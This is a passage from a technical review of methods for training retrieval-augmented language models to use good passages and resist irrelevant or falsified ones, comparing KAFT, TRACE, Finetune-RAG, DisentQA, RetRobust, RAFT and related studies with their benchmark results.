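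Li and colleagues found that each kind of bad passage mostly affected one score. Training T5 XXL with fewer irrelevant passages lowered robustness, and removing counterfactual passages lowered controllability. Adding counterfactual passages also lowered robustness slightly.

Training on "Russia" might also make the model memorize the false fact. Li and colleagues tested the trained models closed-book, without any passages, and counted answers that matched the false ones from the training data. For T5 XXL, the rate went from 6.6 to 6.8 percent, and for PaLM 540B from 0.6 to 0.7 percent. The largest rise was in the smaller T5 model, from 6.1 to 7.2 percent. The models had learned to repeat the false answer when a passage supported it, with little effect on their answers when there was no passage.

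Some of the motivation for KAFT is out of date. In 2022, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to answer from memory when a passage contradicted what they had learned. More recently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 adopted nearly every false answer in Jeripity Venkata's single-sentence tests, so current models may need little training to follow a passage and more training to resist a false one.

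### The cost of asking for an answer that no source supplies

The standard method in these comparisons uses the true answer as the target whether or not the passage supports it. Li and colleagues call this noisy fine-tuning, and most question-answering datasets work this way. RAFT, another recipe, also keeps the true answer as the target in examples without a golden passage. To see the effect of this choice, Li and colleagues compared noisy fine-tuning with versions of KAFT that contained no counterfactual passages. The table gives the share of doctored TriviaQA passages that each model followed.

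| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as every target (noisy fine-tuning) | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT targets, passages filtered by string match | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets, stricter relevance filter | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT targets, TriviaQA removed | 52% | 69% |

None of these models was trained on passages that contradicted the true answer, yet PaLM 62B gave the doctored passage's answer more than three times as often in the last row as in the first.

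Comparing the first and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the choice of target. Li and colleagues built the noisy training set from KAFT's data by removing the counterfactual passages and making every target the true answer. With KAFT's own targets, controllability rose from 15 to 33 percent for PaLM and from 37 to 54 percent for T5. The notes about relevance may also have contributed, since sample outputs from the noisy model lack them.

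The last row is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues removed TriviaQA from the training data because its passages came from a search system and often failed to support the answer even after filtering. But the test questions also came from TriviaQA. Fine-tuning on trivia may strengthen a model's memorised answers, which would make it less likely to abandon them when a passage contradicts them, even if the training passages were clean. That could explain some of the jump from 33 to 52 percent.

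A true target can teach a model to disregard passages when the passage doesn't support it. Suppose a model hasn't stored where the Warsaw Pact dissolved, and it is given the passage about the 1955 signing in Poland with "Hungary" as the target. The loss is $-\log P(\text{Hungary} \mid c+q)$. Reading the passage more carefully can't reduce this loss, because the passage has nothing about 1991. If the passage shifts probability from "Hungary" to "Poland", the loss goes up, and the update weakens that effect. Storing "Hungary" in the weights as the answer to this question does reduce the loss, and it works equally well with any passage or none. Thousands of such examples give the model a lot of practice at answering without using the passage.

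The closed-book target avoids this because the model already gives that answer without a passage, so it has no new fact to memorise. It only has to learn to ignore the irrelevant passage. Examples with relevant passages still train it to read the passage, and they no longer conflict with examples in which reading was useless.

Noisy fine-tuning left models far less robust to irrelevant passages than they were before, even though it included as many irrelevant passages as KAFT. Judging by the ratios for PaLM 540B, the model avoided copying from irrelevant passages nearly four times as often before noisy fine-tuning as after it. Relevant-only fine-tuning reduced robustness even more. Noisy fine-tuning therefore did not simply make models ignore passages, since that should have made them robust.

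The noisy models therefore answered from memory when they should have used the passage, and copied from the passage when they should have ignored it. This may be because the models had strong answers in memory to the controllability questions but no good answer to many of the SQuAD questions. A model that used its memory when it had a strong answer and otherwise took something from the passage would fail both tests. Li and colleagues didn't check this, but if it is right, "neglect" is too simple a description, because noisy fine-tuning teaches the model to choose a source by how well it remembers the subject rather than by whether the passage answers the question.

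### The same test on newer models

More recently, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested true-answer targets in isolation in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on multiple-choice exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every run used the same questions and true answers, but the eight short documents before each question were either about that question or about one from another subject, such as health statements before a law question. Other runs had no documents. The models then answered new questions with documents that supported the right answer, with documents that steered them towards a wrong one, and with no documents. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models.

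| Model and fine-tuning | Supporting documents | Misleading documents | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, none | 60.7 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| 0.6B, no documents | 49.7 | 26.9 | 32.3 |
| 0.6B, irrelevant documents | 47.7 | 25.6 | 28.6 |
| 0.6B, relevant documents | 73.8 | 8.9 | 23.2 |
| 14B, none | 85.4 | 36.9 | 63.5 |
| 14B, no documents | 86.6 | 43.4 | 64.1 |
| 14B, irrelevant documents | 86.3 | 43.0 | 64.7 |
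| 14B, relevant documents | 89.8 | 28.5 | 58.4 |

Training the smallest model to give the true answer when the documents were irrelevant taught it to neglect documents in general. It resisted misleading documents better but lost 13 points when the documents were good. Training it on relevant documents made it rely more on both good and misleading documents.

Each model scored almost the same whether it was trained with irrelevant documents or with none. So the models don't seem to have learned much about irrelevance from the irrelevant documents. They learned to answer from the question alone, as they would have without documents.

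The 14B model did not get worse on supporting documents. It could already answer nearly two thirds of the questions from memory, so the true answer was less often one it didn't know. That fits Li and colleagues' explanation, but larger models differ in many other ways too. Multiple-choice questions also always list the right answer among the options, so no target was quite as impossible as "Hungary" was.

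### Keeping the true answer but dropping the impossible examples

If the trouble comes from true answers that the model has no source for, a developer can keep the true-answer policy and discard those examples. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with TRACE, a method in *Parameters vs. Context*. They first ask the model each question without the passage, then label the example by whether the true answer is in the model's memory, the passage or both, and discard it if the answer is in neither. The doctored Warsaw Pact passage therefore stays in the training data only if the model can answer "Hungary" from memory.

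TRACE also trains the model away from specific wrong answers. For an answer like "Russia", it adds a term of the form

$$-\log\big(1-P(y^-_t \mid x', y^-_{<t})\big)$$

which grows as the model gives more probability to each token $y^-_t$ of the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues collect these wrong answers from debates, in which the model proposes answers to a question and a stronger model criticises them. The debates happen only while they build the training data.

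On single-step questions with wrong passages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.3 EM before training, 22.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5 after TRACE. Its closed-book score was 32.3. With correct passages, the three scores were 74.4, 74.7 and 86.9. Because TRACE improved scores with both wrong and correct passages, its gains can't be explained by the model learning to ignore passages in general.

Some of the gain also came from finishing answers rather than from better judgment. Fine-tuned models sometimes started on the right answer and stopped too soon, writing "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom", which scores zero on exact match. TRACE includes extra loss terms to prevent this. Without them, the score with wrong passages dropped to 32.1, almost the same as the closed-book score, while the score with correct passages stayed at 85.9. The part of TRACE that concerns sources therefore seems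 to have made the model robust to wrong passages, and the extra terms raised its score further. The wrong passages also came from an existing benchmark, and a model may learn to recognise how a benchmark makes them.

### A true document beside a false one

TRACE relies on the model's memory to expose a false passage, which won't work for a private contract or an obscure technical report that the model has never seen. *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) instead puts the true answer into the input next to the false one. In the Warsaw Pact example, the model would see both versions of the passage and have to answer "Hungary".

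Each of their 1,653 examples has a question, an extract from a real document, a fabricated extract and an answer. The real extracts come from legal documents, scientific papers, news and other sources. GPT-4o wrote the fabricated extracts, and it also wrote the target answers, using only the real ones. The aim is for the model to answer as if the fabricated document $d_f$ weren't there:

$$P(a \mid q, d_c, d_f)\ \rightarrow\ P(a \mid q, d_c)$$

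where $d_c$ is the correct document. Lee, Lin and Tan fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for just 20 steps, about one pass through the training data.

Another copy of GPT-4o judged each response, given the question and the real document. It marked a response as accurate if it contained no details from outside that document. Accuracy rose from 76.97 to 98.18 percent, or from 127 to 162 accurate responses on a test set of about 165 questions. A second version, which wrapped each document in labelled tags, went from 78.79 to 96.97 percent. Lee, Lin and Tan discuss why plain text might work better than tags, but the final results differ by only two questions.

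The judge counts a response that answers only part of the question as accurate, provided it adds nothing. Vague answers probably don't explain the improvement, though, because the judge also rated the final plain-text model 9.77 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.02 for depth. A true detail from the model's own memory counts as an error, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to stop adding things, not from learning to spot the fabricated document.

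It isn't obvious how the model could spot the fabricated document. The instructions in every example forbid it to use its own knowledge, and it would have none about an obscure document. Lee, Lin and Tan hoped it would pick up clues that people notice, such as a date that is out of place or a company with a similar name. But the real extracts came from many sources and GPT-4o wrote every fabricated one, so the model could also succeed by preferring text that doesn't read like GPT-4o's. They acknowledge that the fabricated text may differ from real retrieval errors, and that always having one true and one false document makes the task artificially simple. A test with two fabricated documents, or with a false one written by a person, would help show which clues the model uses.

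KAFT and Finetune-RAG set opposite training targets for the doctored passage, but they don't strictly conflict. In KAFT, the doctored passage is the only relevant one, while in Finetune-RAG a better one is also available. A model could in principle learn both, by following a relevant passage when it is the only one and comparing passages when there are several.

### Refusing when neither source has the answer

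KAFT's "unsure" targets and TRACE's exclusions deal with questions the model can't answer from either its memory or the passages, but neither method does much to teach the model to refuse them. Such questions are common. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that they made up 1,241 of 3,610 Natural Questions test items for Llama-2-7B with three retrieved passages.

Sun and colleagues sort training questions into four groups by whether the model can answer from memory and whether the passages contain or imply the true answer. They then train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They combine this with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

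Sun and colleagues treat the doctored Warsaw Pact passage as lacking the answer. A model that can answer "Hungary" from memory would be trained to prefer that answer both to the wrong one it gives with the bad passage and to "I don't know". For a model that can't, the preferred answer would be "I don't know", and the rejected answers would include "Hungary". Sun and colleagues reject the true answer in this case because rewarding it without evidence could encourage speculation. Noisy fine-tuning does the reverse and trains the model to answer "Hungary" in the same situation.

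One study started from models that other researchers had already trained on bad passages, including those of Fang and colleagues and Yoran and colleagues. Neither of these ever refused, even when no source had the answer. Training Fang and colleagues' Llama-2-7B model to refuse raised its accuracy from 46.2 to 64.1 percent, counting justified refusals as correct. The model then refused 65.0 percent of the questions it should have refused.

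On questions the model could have answered, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.9 percent when the answer was only in its memory, and from 61.7 to 52.8 percent when the answer was only in the passages. More than a third of its refusals were unnecessary. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is, so it can't be judged from an overall score that gives a refusal the same credit as a correct answer.

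A simpler rule is to train the model to refuse whenever the passages lack the answer. When Sun and colleagues tried this, accuracy on questions the model could answer only from memory dropped to 43.4 percent. Chain-of-Note, which trains a model to write notes on its passages before answering, also uses refusals as training targets.

### Giving both answers

All of these methods choose one answer during training, which means deciding in advance how far to trust the passages. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, avoid the decision by training the model to give two answers at once, one from the passage and one from memory. For the Warsaw Pact question, the targets would be:

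| Passage in the input | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original, naming Hungary | Hungary | Hungary |
| Doctored, naming Russia | Russia | Hungary |
| Random, or none | unanswerable | Hungary |

Giving both the document's answer and the model's own suits a system in which a person or another program has information about how reliable the passages are. The system could report that the document's answer is Russia and the model's answer from memory is Hungary, and leave the choice to the reader. Giving both answers doesn't help anyone decide which is true.

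Neeman and colleagues built the examples from Natural Questions, using Longpre and colleagues' swapping program, and fine-tuned T5 models of two sizes. The larger model (11 billion parameters) gave the passage's answer for 84.91 percent of doctored passages, compared with 66.81 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 79.34 to 78.10 percent. A model trained on the same passages to give only one answer scored 84.98 percent on the doctored ones, so the gain didn't come from asking for two answers.

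Training on doctored passages also helped the model recognise random ones. A two-answer model trained on only original, random and empty passages correctly called a random passage unanswerable 35.60 percent of the time, compared with 99.49 percent when doctored passages were added. When the first model failed, it always gave the same answer twice, and in most cases it had copied its memory-based answer into the slot for the passage. It had never seen an example in which the passage and memory gave two different answers, so little in its training pushed it to keep them apart. The effect was smaller in the 770-million-parameter T5, which already scored 63.81 percent without doctored passages.

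With all the training data, the two answers were identical for only 18.46 percent of the doctored passages, against more than 92 percent without either the doctored or the unanswerable examples. The model still sometimes gave the passage's answer as its remembered one, or the reverse. It gave Robert Remak as both answers when a passage named him instead of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, and Johnny Depp as both when a passage replaced him with Ben Savage in *Pirates of the Caribbean*.

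The answer from memory is the less accurate of the two. With no passage, it was right 31.14 percent of the time, slightly better than a model trained only to answer closed-book. When the model was given a passage whose correct answer had been replaced with a false one, accuracy rose to 44.69 percent. An answer drawn only from memory shouldn't improve with a falsified passage, and Neeman and colleagues suspect that the model was using hints left in the text around the replaced answer. On questions whose answers never appeared in the training data, accuracy without a passage was 7.40 percent.

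The choice of training target may be part of the problem. Neeman and colleagues used the dataset's true answer as the memory-based answer for every question, including those the model couldn't have answered from memory, whereas KAFT would have used the model's own answer from memory. A model that can't produce "Hungary" from memory is still trained to give it as the memory-based answer, and if the passage about the meeting offers any clue, using it lowers the loss.

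## Fine-tuning on a mix of good and bad passages

The simplest way to train on bad passages is to change only the data. A developer attaches good passages to some questions and bad ones to others, uses the true answer as the target for every question, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The two best-known recipes are RetRobust (2023) and RAFT (2024). Both started from Llama-2 models, which are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But researchers still reuse the recipes and compare newer methods against them.

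RetRobust is meant for questions on any subject, where the model should use helpful passages and ignore the rest. RAFT prepares a model for one fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, and trains it to memorise some of them.

### RetRobust

RetRobust, by Yoran and colleagues, trains a model on equal shares of top-ranked, low-ranked (about ninth on average) and random passages. For the *General Hospital* question, the passage might be a cast list, Jason Gerhardt's biography or a page about bridges, but the target answer is always "Steve Burton".

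Yoran and colleagues trained on only 1,000 questions for Natural Questions, while KAFT used more than 200,000 examples. They also used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. No run took longer than three and a half hours on a single graphics processor.

A correct answer is a poor training target when neither the passage nor the model's memory contains it. To reduce the number of such targets, Yoran and colleagues dropped the questions that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, couldn't answer without a passage. This removes the most obscure questions, but Llama-2-13B is much smaller and may not be able to answer all the remaining ones from memory.

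### Questions that need several searches

One question in 2WikiMQA asks where Isabella of Bourbon's father died. A single search may not answer it, so the model first searches for who her father was, then for where he died. A bad passage at one step can make the later steps fail. When Llama-2-13B was guided only by worked examples and given random passages, it failed to reach a final answer within five steps on 37.0 percent of 2WikiMQA questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop. With Google's top results, it failed to do so on 0.4 percent.

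Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of the errors on 2WikiMQA. With random passages, 60 percent of the errors were in the intermediate questions the model generated, while with low-ranked passages, 68 percent were in the intermediate answers.

Training on such questions requires the steps as well as the final answer, and GPT-3 wrote both without seeing any passages. But a model can reach the right answer by wrong steps, especially when the answer is yes or no. 2WikiMQA lists the correct intermediate answers, so Yoran and colleagues discarded any set of steps that didn't contain them. StrategyQA, which asks questions like whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, doesn't list them. For each of its questions, GPT-3 wrote five separate solutions, and they kept one only if all five reached the correct answer, which random guesses would do about once in 32 questions.

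They then checked 50 of the remaining solutions from each dataset by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct for StrategyQA and more than 95 percent for 2WikiMQA. Each step became a separate training example with its own top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, so 500 questions from 2WikiMQA produced 1,539 examples.

### A filter instead of training

Yoran and colleagues first tried an alternative to fine-tuning, an entailment filter that leaves the language model unchanged. A small entailment model estimates the probability that the retrieved passage supports the answer the language model generated with it. If that probability is below one half, the system uses the closed-book answer instead.

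With random passages, the filter restored the closed-book score exactly on all five test sets. With Google's top result, it lowered the Natural Questions score from 41.0 to 38.4, a much smaller loss than the 16 points on 2WikiMQA. A multi-step question has more chances to fail because every intermediate answer has to pass, and a single rejection discards all the retrieved text. Even with top results, the entailment model gave a probability below one third for 83 percent of 2WikiMQA questions, compared with 33 percent on Natural Questions.

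For StrategyQA, the figure was 96%. The filter rejected nearly every passage, so the system was answering from memory. Filtering raised accuracy with the top result from 62.1% to 65.6%, which only matches the closed-book score.

A better entailment model would fix only part of this. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases per dataset in which the filter gave a low probability although the passage had led to the right answer. In about half, the filter was wrong and the passage did support the answer. In at least a third of the others, even a perfect entailment model would reject the passage, because the answer didn't follow from it alone. The model may have combined the passage with information learned in training.

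### What the mixture adds

To find out what the bad passages contribute, Yoran and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-2-13B on the same questions. The first was trained without passages, the second with only top results, and the third with the RetRobust mixture. The table gives each version's scores on 500 questions from each dataset, averaged over three training runs. The first version was the only one they tested without a passage.

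| Dataset and test passage | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, none | 34.1 | – | – |
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Natural Questions, random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, none | 42.2 | – | – |
| 2WikiMQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
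| 2WikiMQA, low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, none | 69.8 | – | – |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

On Natural Questions, training on the mixture raised the score with random passages from 31.4 to 33.8, almost the closed-book score of 34.1. It lowered the score with the top result by 0.6 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs. A model that had learned to ignore all passages would have scored about 34 with the top result, but the model trained on the mixture scored 45.7. So ignoring all passages can't explain the improvement on Natural Questions, and the same argument holds for 2WikiMQA.

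StrategyQA is an exception. The mixture-trained model scored 70.1 with the top result and 69.9 with a random passage, both close to the closed-book score of 69.8, which is consistent with a model that ignores its passages.

Most of the benefit of good passages didn't depend on training with them. The version trained without passages gained 8.7 points on Natural Questions from Google's top result, and training on passages added about three more. Fine-tuning on the dataset also helps by itself, which complicates a comparison with a larger model. Llama-2-70B, given only worked examples, scored at most 42.4 with the top result. The 13B model trained on the mixture beat that, but so did the 13B model trained without passages, at 42.8.

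These results show an easy kind of selection, since a model can reject a random passage by its subject alone. Low-ranked passages should be harder to judge, but on Natural Questions they raised the score of even the version trained without passages from 34.1 to 37.0, so many of them must have been useful. Training on the mixture had no advantage over training on top results there.

None of the passages was counterfactual. Google's top result usually agrees with the true answer, so a model that always takes its answer from a passage on the right subject would do well in all of these tests. But it would also repeat the error in a cast list altered to name the wrong actor as Jason. RetRobust does not train the model to resist such errors, and Yoran and colleagues did not test for them.

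Training on a mix may also have only a small advantage over training on ordinary search results when the model gets several passages at once. *CL-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-implemented RetRobust on Llama-3-8B. RetRobust averaged 55.90 EM across four datasets, against 55.66 for training on the plain top five results and 50.94 for training on golden passages. The top five results probably contain enough bad passages already.

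### Does it carry over to new questions?

Yoran and colleagues also trained the three versions on StrategyQA and 2WikiMQA together and tested them on two datasets they hadn't seen. Bamboogle has 120 multi-step questions, such as one about the maximum airspeed of the third fastest bird. Fermi has 286 estimation problems, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received, with answers scored by order of magnitude.

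| Dataset and test passage | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle, none | 40.8 | – | – |
| Bamboogle, top result | 57.4 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| Bamboogle, random | 29.8 | 38.4 | 43.6 |
| Fermi, none | 29.3 | – | – |
| Fermi, top result | 31.3 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Fermi, random | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

On Bamboogle, training on the mixture gave the best results with both kinds of passage, and random passages didn't lower accuracy below the closed-book score. On Fermi, training on the mixture was no better than training on top results, and providing the top result didn't improve on the closed-book score.

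Even on Bamboogle, fine-tuning wasn't clearly worthwhile. Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning scored 47.4 closed-book and 68.0 with the top search result, both higher than the fine-tuned versions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because its prompt had four worked examples and theirs had one. Fine-tuning did help with random passages, where the model without it scored 39.5. But these passages came from the same kind of search as in training, so the test covers new questions but not new kinds of bad passage.

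### RAFT

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares answering from retrieved documents to an open-book exam. A model that gets documents without any training on them is like a student who brings the textbook but hasn't studied. Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone is like studying without practising how to look things up. The paper's method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, trains the model to answer questions with documents provided, then tests it on documents from the same collection.

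Each training example has a question $q$ and several documents. A fraction $P$ of the examples contain a golden document $d^*$ and a set of distractors, and the others contain only distractors:

$$\text{fraction } P:\quad q + d^* + d_1 + \dots + d_k \rightarrow a^*$$

$$\text{fraction } 1-P:\quad q + d_1 + \dots + d_k \rightarrow a^*$$

In the main experiments, each golden document came with four distractors. Some questions need more than one golden document.

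The target $a^*$ is longer than in RetRobust. GPT-4 received the question, the documents and the correct answer, and wrote reasoning that leads to the answer and quotes the documents word for word. For example, one question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target quotes one document linking the family to The Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi, then answers "Delhi". The other documents include a passage about a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta.

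Both lines of the recipe have the same target, so as written, examples without the golden document still train the model to quote that document from memory.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately for five datasets. PubMedQA asks yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The other three test whether a model can write the correct line of code to call a machine-learning model, given the documentation of Hugging Face, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub.

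| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Fine-tuned and tested without documents | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Fine-tuned without documents, tested with retrieval | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
| RAFT with short answers | 68.30 | 25.62 | 59.07 | 86.56 | 83.21 |
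| GPT-3.5, with retrieval | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |

RAFT beat both the original Llama-2-7B and conventionally fine-tuned versions of it on every dataset. GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned for these tasks, scored higher on HotpotQA, with 41.5 against RAFT's 35.28. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT was at most 0.3 points ahead of a model given no documents, so those two datasets offer little evidence about how well RAFT uses documents.

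The largest gains are also misleading. Llama-2-7B's score of 0.03 on HotpotQA understates how much it understood. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to answers written in a different style from the reference answers, and any fine-tuning on the dataset would correct some of that mismatch.

### How much comes from the reasoning

The row for RAFT with short answers comes from an ablation in which Zhang and colleagues removed the written reasoning but kept the documents, to see how much the reasoning contributed. Scores fell by 9.7 points on HotpotQA and 14.9 on Hugging Face, but rose slightly on Torch Hub. Without the reasoning, RAFT did worse than the better of the two conventionally fine-tuned baselines on three of the five datasets, so training with distractors did not reliably improve results on its own.

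Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* and got similar results. They kept the golden documents in every training example and used GPT-3.5 to write the reasoning. The table shows exact match (EM) scores on HotpotQA.

| Training | Tested with golden documents only | Tested with distractors added |
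|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 45.26 | 27.40 |
| RAFT with short answers | 52.38 | 28.74 |
| RAFT with reasoning | 54.20 | 39.48 |

RAFT scored 12 points higher than conventional fine-tuning with retrieval when the test included distractors. Zhang and colleagues had reported a 31-point lead, mostly because their baseline scored only 4.41. Nearly all of the 12 points came from the reasoning. Training on documents with short answers added 1.3 points when distractors were present, a small gain from training on distractors.

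Reasoning helped by 10.7 points when the test included distractors, but by only 1.8 when it had only golden documents. That suggests reasoning helps the model find the right passage, perhaps because the model has to quote the passage before it answers. On PubMedQA, training with short answers hurt performance. The model scored 54.80, while a model fine-tuned without documents scored 71.71 with retrieval and 53.91 without it. The short-answer model seems to have gained almost nothing from its documents, perhaps because one-word targets do too little to train it to use them.

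It isn't clear whether the quotations themselves help or just the reasoning in general. A small model also learns from imitating GPT-4's or GPT-3.5's explanations, whatever they quote. Neither group trained a model on reasoning without quotations, which would have separated the two effects.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *AccurateRAG*, got better results than RAFT on four of its five datasets without any reasoning from GPT-4. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, always kept the golden passage, and used their own search system's top results as distractors. Their model scored 45.71 on HotpotQA, ten points above RAFT, but 68.36 on Hugging Face, nearly six below. They had fine-tuned the search system too, so their model may have had better passages at test time. Still, quoted reasoning isn't the only way to get a good score on HotpotQA.

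### Why leave out the golden passage?

Zhang and colleagues explain that leaving out the golden document forces the model to memorise the answer instead of working it out from the text. This makes sense for a fixed collection, such as a manual that doesn't change. If the search system misses the right page, a model that has memorised it can still answer correctly. But with a price list that changes every month, memorised answers go out of date, and training on answers that the retrieved passages don't support may also teach the model to neglect the current list.

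There is only weak evidence that leaving the golden document out of some training examples helps. Zhang and colleagues tried different values of $P$ on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the dataset, and at 100 percent the golden document is never removed. They gave the model the golden document and four distractors with every test question, so they didn't test failed searches, when memorised answers should be most useful.

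The best number of distractors also varied by dataset. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on the top three search results, the best training mix paired one golden document with three distractors for Natural Questions, two distractors for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA. Training on golden documents alone generally did worse.

In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on questions about two IBM technical books published after the model's release, so it had to learn their contents from the training. At test time, the model received the top five passages retrieved from a larger collection. They counted a search as successful if at least one passage came from the document the question was based on, even if that passage did not contain the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers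 that Llama-3.3-70B judged correct.

| Model | Book 1, search failed | Book 1, search succeeded | Book 2, search failed | Book 2, search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.4 | 94.1 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuned without documents | 79.5 | 84.8 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| RAFT | 78.4 | 87.6 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| PA-RAG | 89.8 | 96.1 | 82.8 | 87.4 |

When the search failed, RAFT improved on the untrained model by 22 points on the first book and 16 on the second, as the argument for memorisation predicts. But fine-tuning without documents did just as well on the first book, so the model didn't need practice with distractors to memorise the material. On the second book, RAFT did much better than fine-tuning without documents.

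When the search succeeded, RAFT lost 6.5 points on the first book and gained 6.0 on the second. On the first book, the RAFT model seems to have neglected the passages, since the untrained model answered 94.1 percent of those questions correctly just by reading them. RAFT doesn't always cause this, since the second book showed a gain. These models were apparently trained on plain answers without RAFT's quoted reasoning, which may have made them worse at using the passages. RAFT also lowered the model's average score on four general tests by about five points, from 56.4.

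### Memorising some chapters and reading others

In ordinary RAFT, some training questions come with their golden passage and the rest don't. Bhushan and colleagues suspected that this would teach the model to memorise some parts of a book and look up others. To test this, they removed the golden passages from every training question about chapters 1 to 3 of the first book and kept them for every question about chapters 4 and 5. They compared this model with one trained with golden passages removed from questions at random, and measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

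| Chapters and training | Search failed | Search succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, golden passage never present | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| 1–3, random assignment | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| 4–5, golden passage always present | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| 4–5, random assignment | 75.0 | 80.5 |

The model recalled chapters 1 to 3 as well as the comparison model did, but it made less use of good passages about them. For chapters 4 and 5, it used good passages almost as well as the comparison model but recalled much less. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to always ignore the context for the first three chapters. A loss of 3.9 points suggests that it only partly ignored the context. The loss also suggests that how much the model used the context depended partly on the subject of the question, when it would be more useful for this to depend on whether the passage answers the question.

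The obvious remedy is to show every question both with and without its golden passage, so that the model can't tell from the subject which source to use. This raised RAFT's overall recall from 70.6 to 72.5 on the first book and from 70.9 to 71.4 on the second. The full method, PA-RAG, reached 77.6 and 76.4. It trains on several differently worded answers to each question, which are paired with different kinds of passage by chance. Without the extra answers, its recall on the first book fell to 72.0, so most of the improvement came from them. They probably helped the model learn the facts, whereas a single answer would encourage it to memorise one sentence.

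Memorisation can also be a security problem. Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, built an assistant for IBM's chip designers. Its search system withholds documents from staff who don't have permission to read them, but it can't withhold what the model has memorised. To check for leaks, they took 100 training questions and removed any retrieved text that came from the documents containing the answers. A correct answer would then suggest that the model had memorised the document, which would be a leak here but would count as success for RAFT's original purpose.

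### Answers that cite missing evidence

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) found no benefit from training a much newer model with retrieved passages. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, they fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on questions from the US exam for nuclear reactor operators. One version trained on questions and written explanations alone. Another, which they call RAFT, also had the top four search results in its training input, though without a planned division into golden passages and distractors. Both were given retrieved passages at test time. With one way of dividing the reference books into passages, the first version scored 79.77% and RAFT scored 77.47%. With another, they scored 77.62% and 75.47%.

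Each difference is only about 15 questions out of 697, so chance could account for much of it. RAFT also had little room to improve the results, because the plain version scored 75.61% without any passages and the search covered only a small set of relevant handbooks. Hwang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the training may have taught the RAFT version to make confident claims without support. A stronger model wrote the explanations from one set of passages, but the RAFT version trained with passages from a different search system, so the explanations it learned to produce could include facts missing from its passages. The researchers haven't tested this, but could by measuring how much the two sets of passages overlap.

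The original RAFT has the same mismatch by design whenever it removes the golden document and keeps the quotations. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) avoids it by having GPT-4o-mini write each target from the supplied documents alone and state when they are not enough to answer the question. The training examples include the golden passage 70 percent of the time and use distractors from the system's own search. The 30 percent without the golden passage therefore train the model to abstain, whereas RAFT would train it to answer from memory. The model loses the ability to answer after a failed search, but because regulators keep revising financial rules, abstaining is safer than giving a memorised answer.

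## Training on the passage the model handles worst

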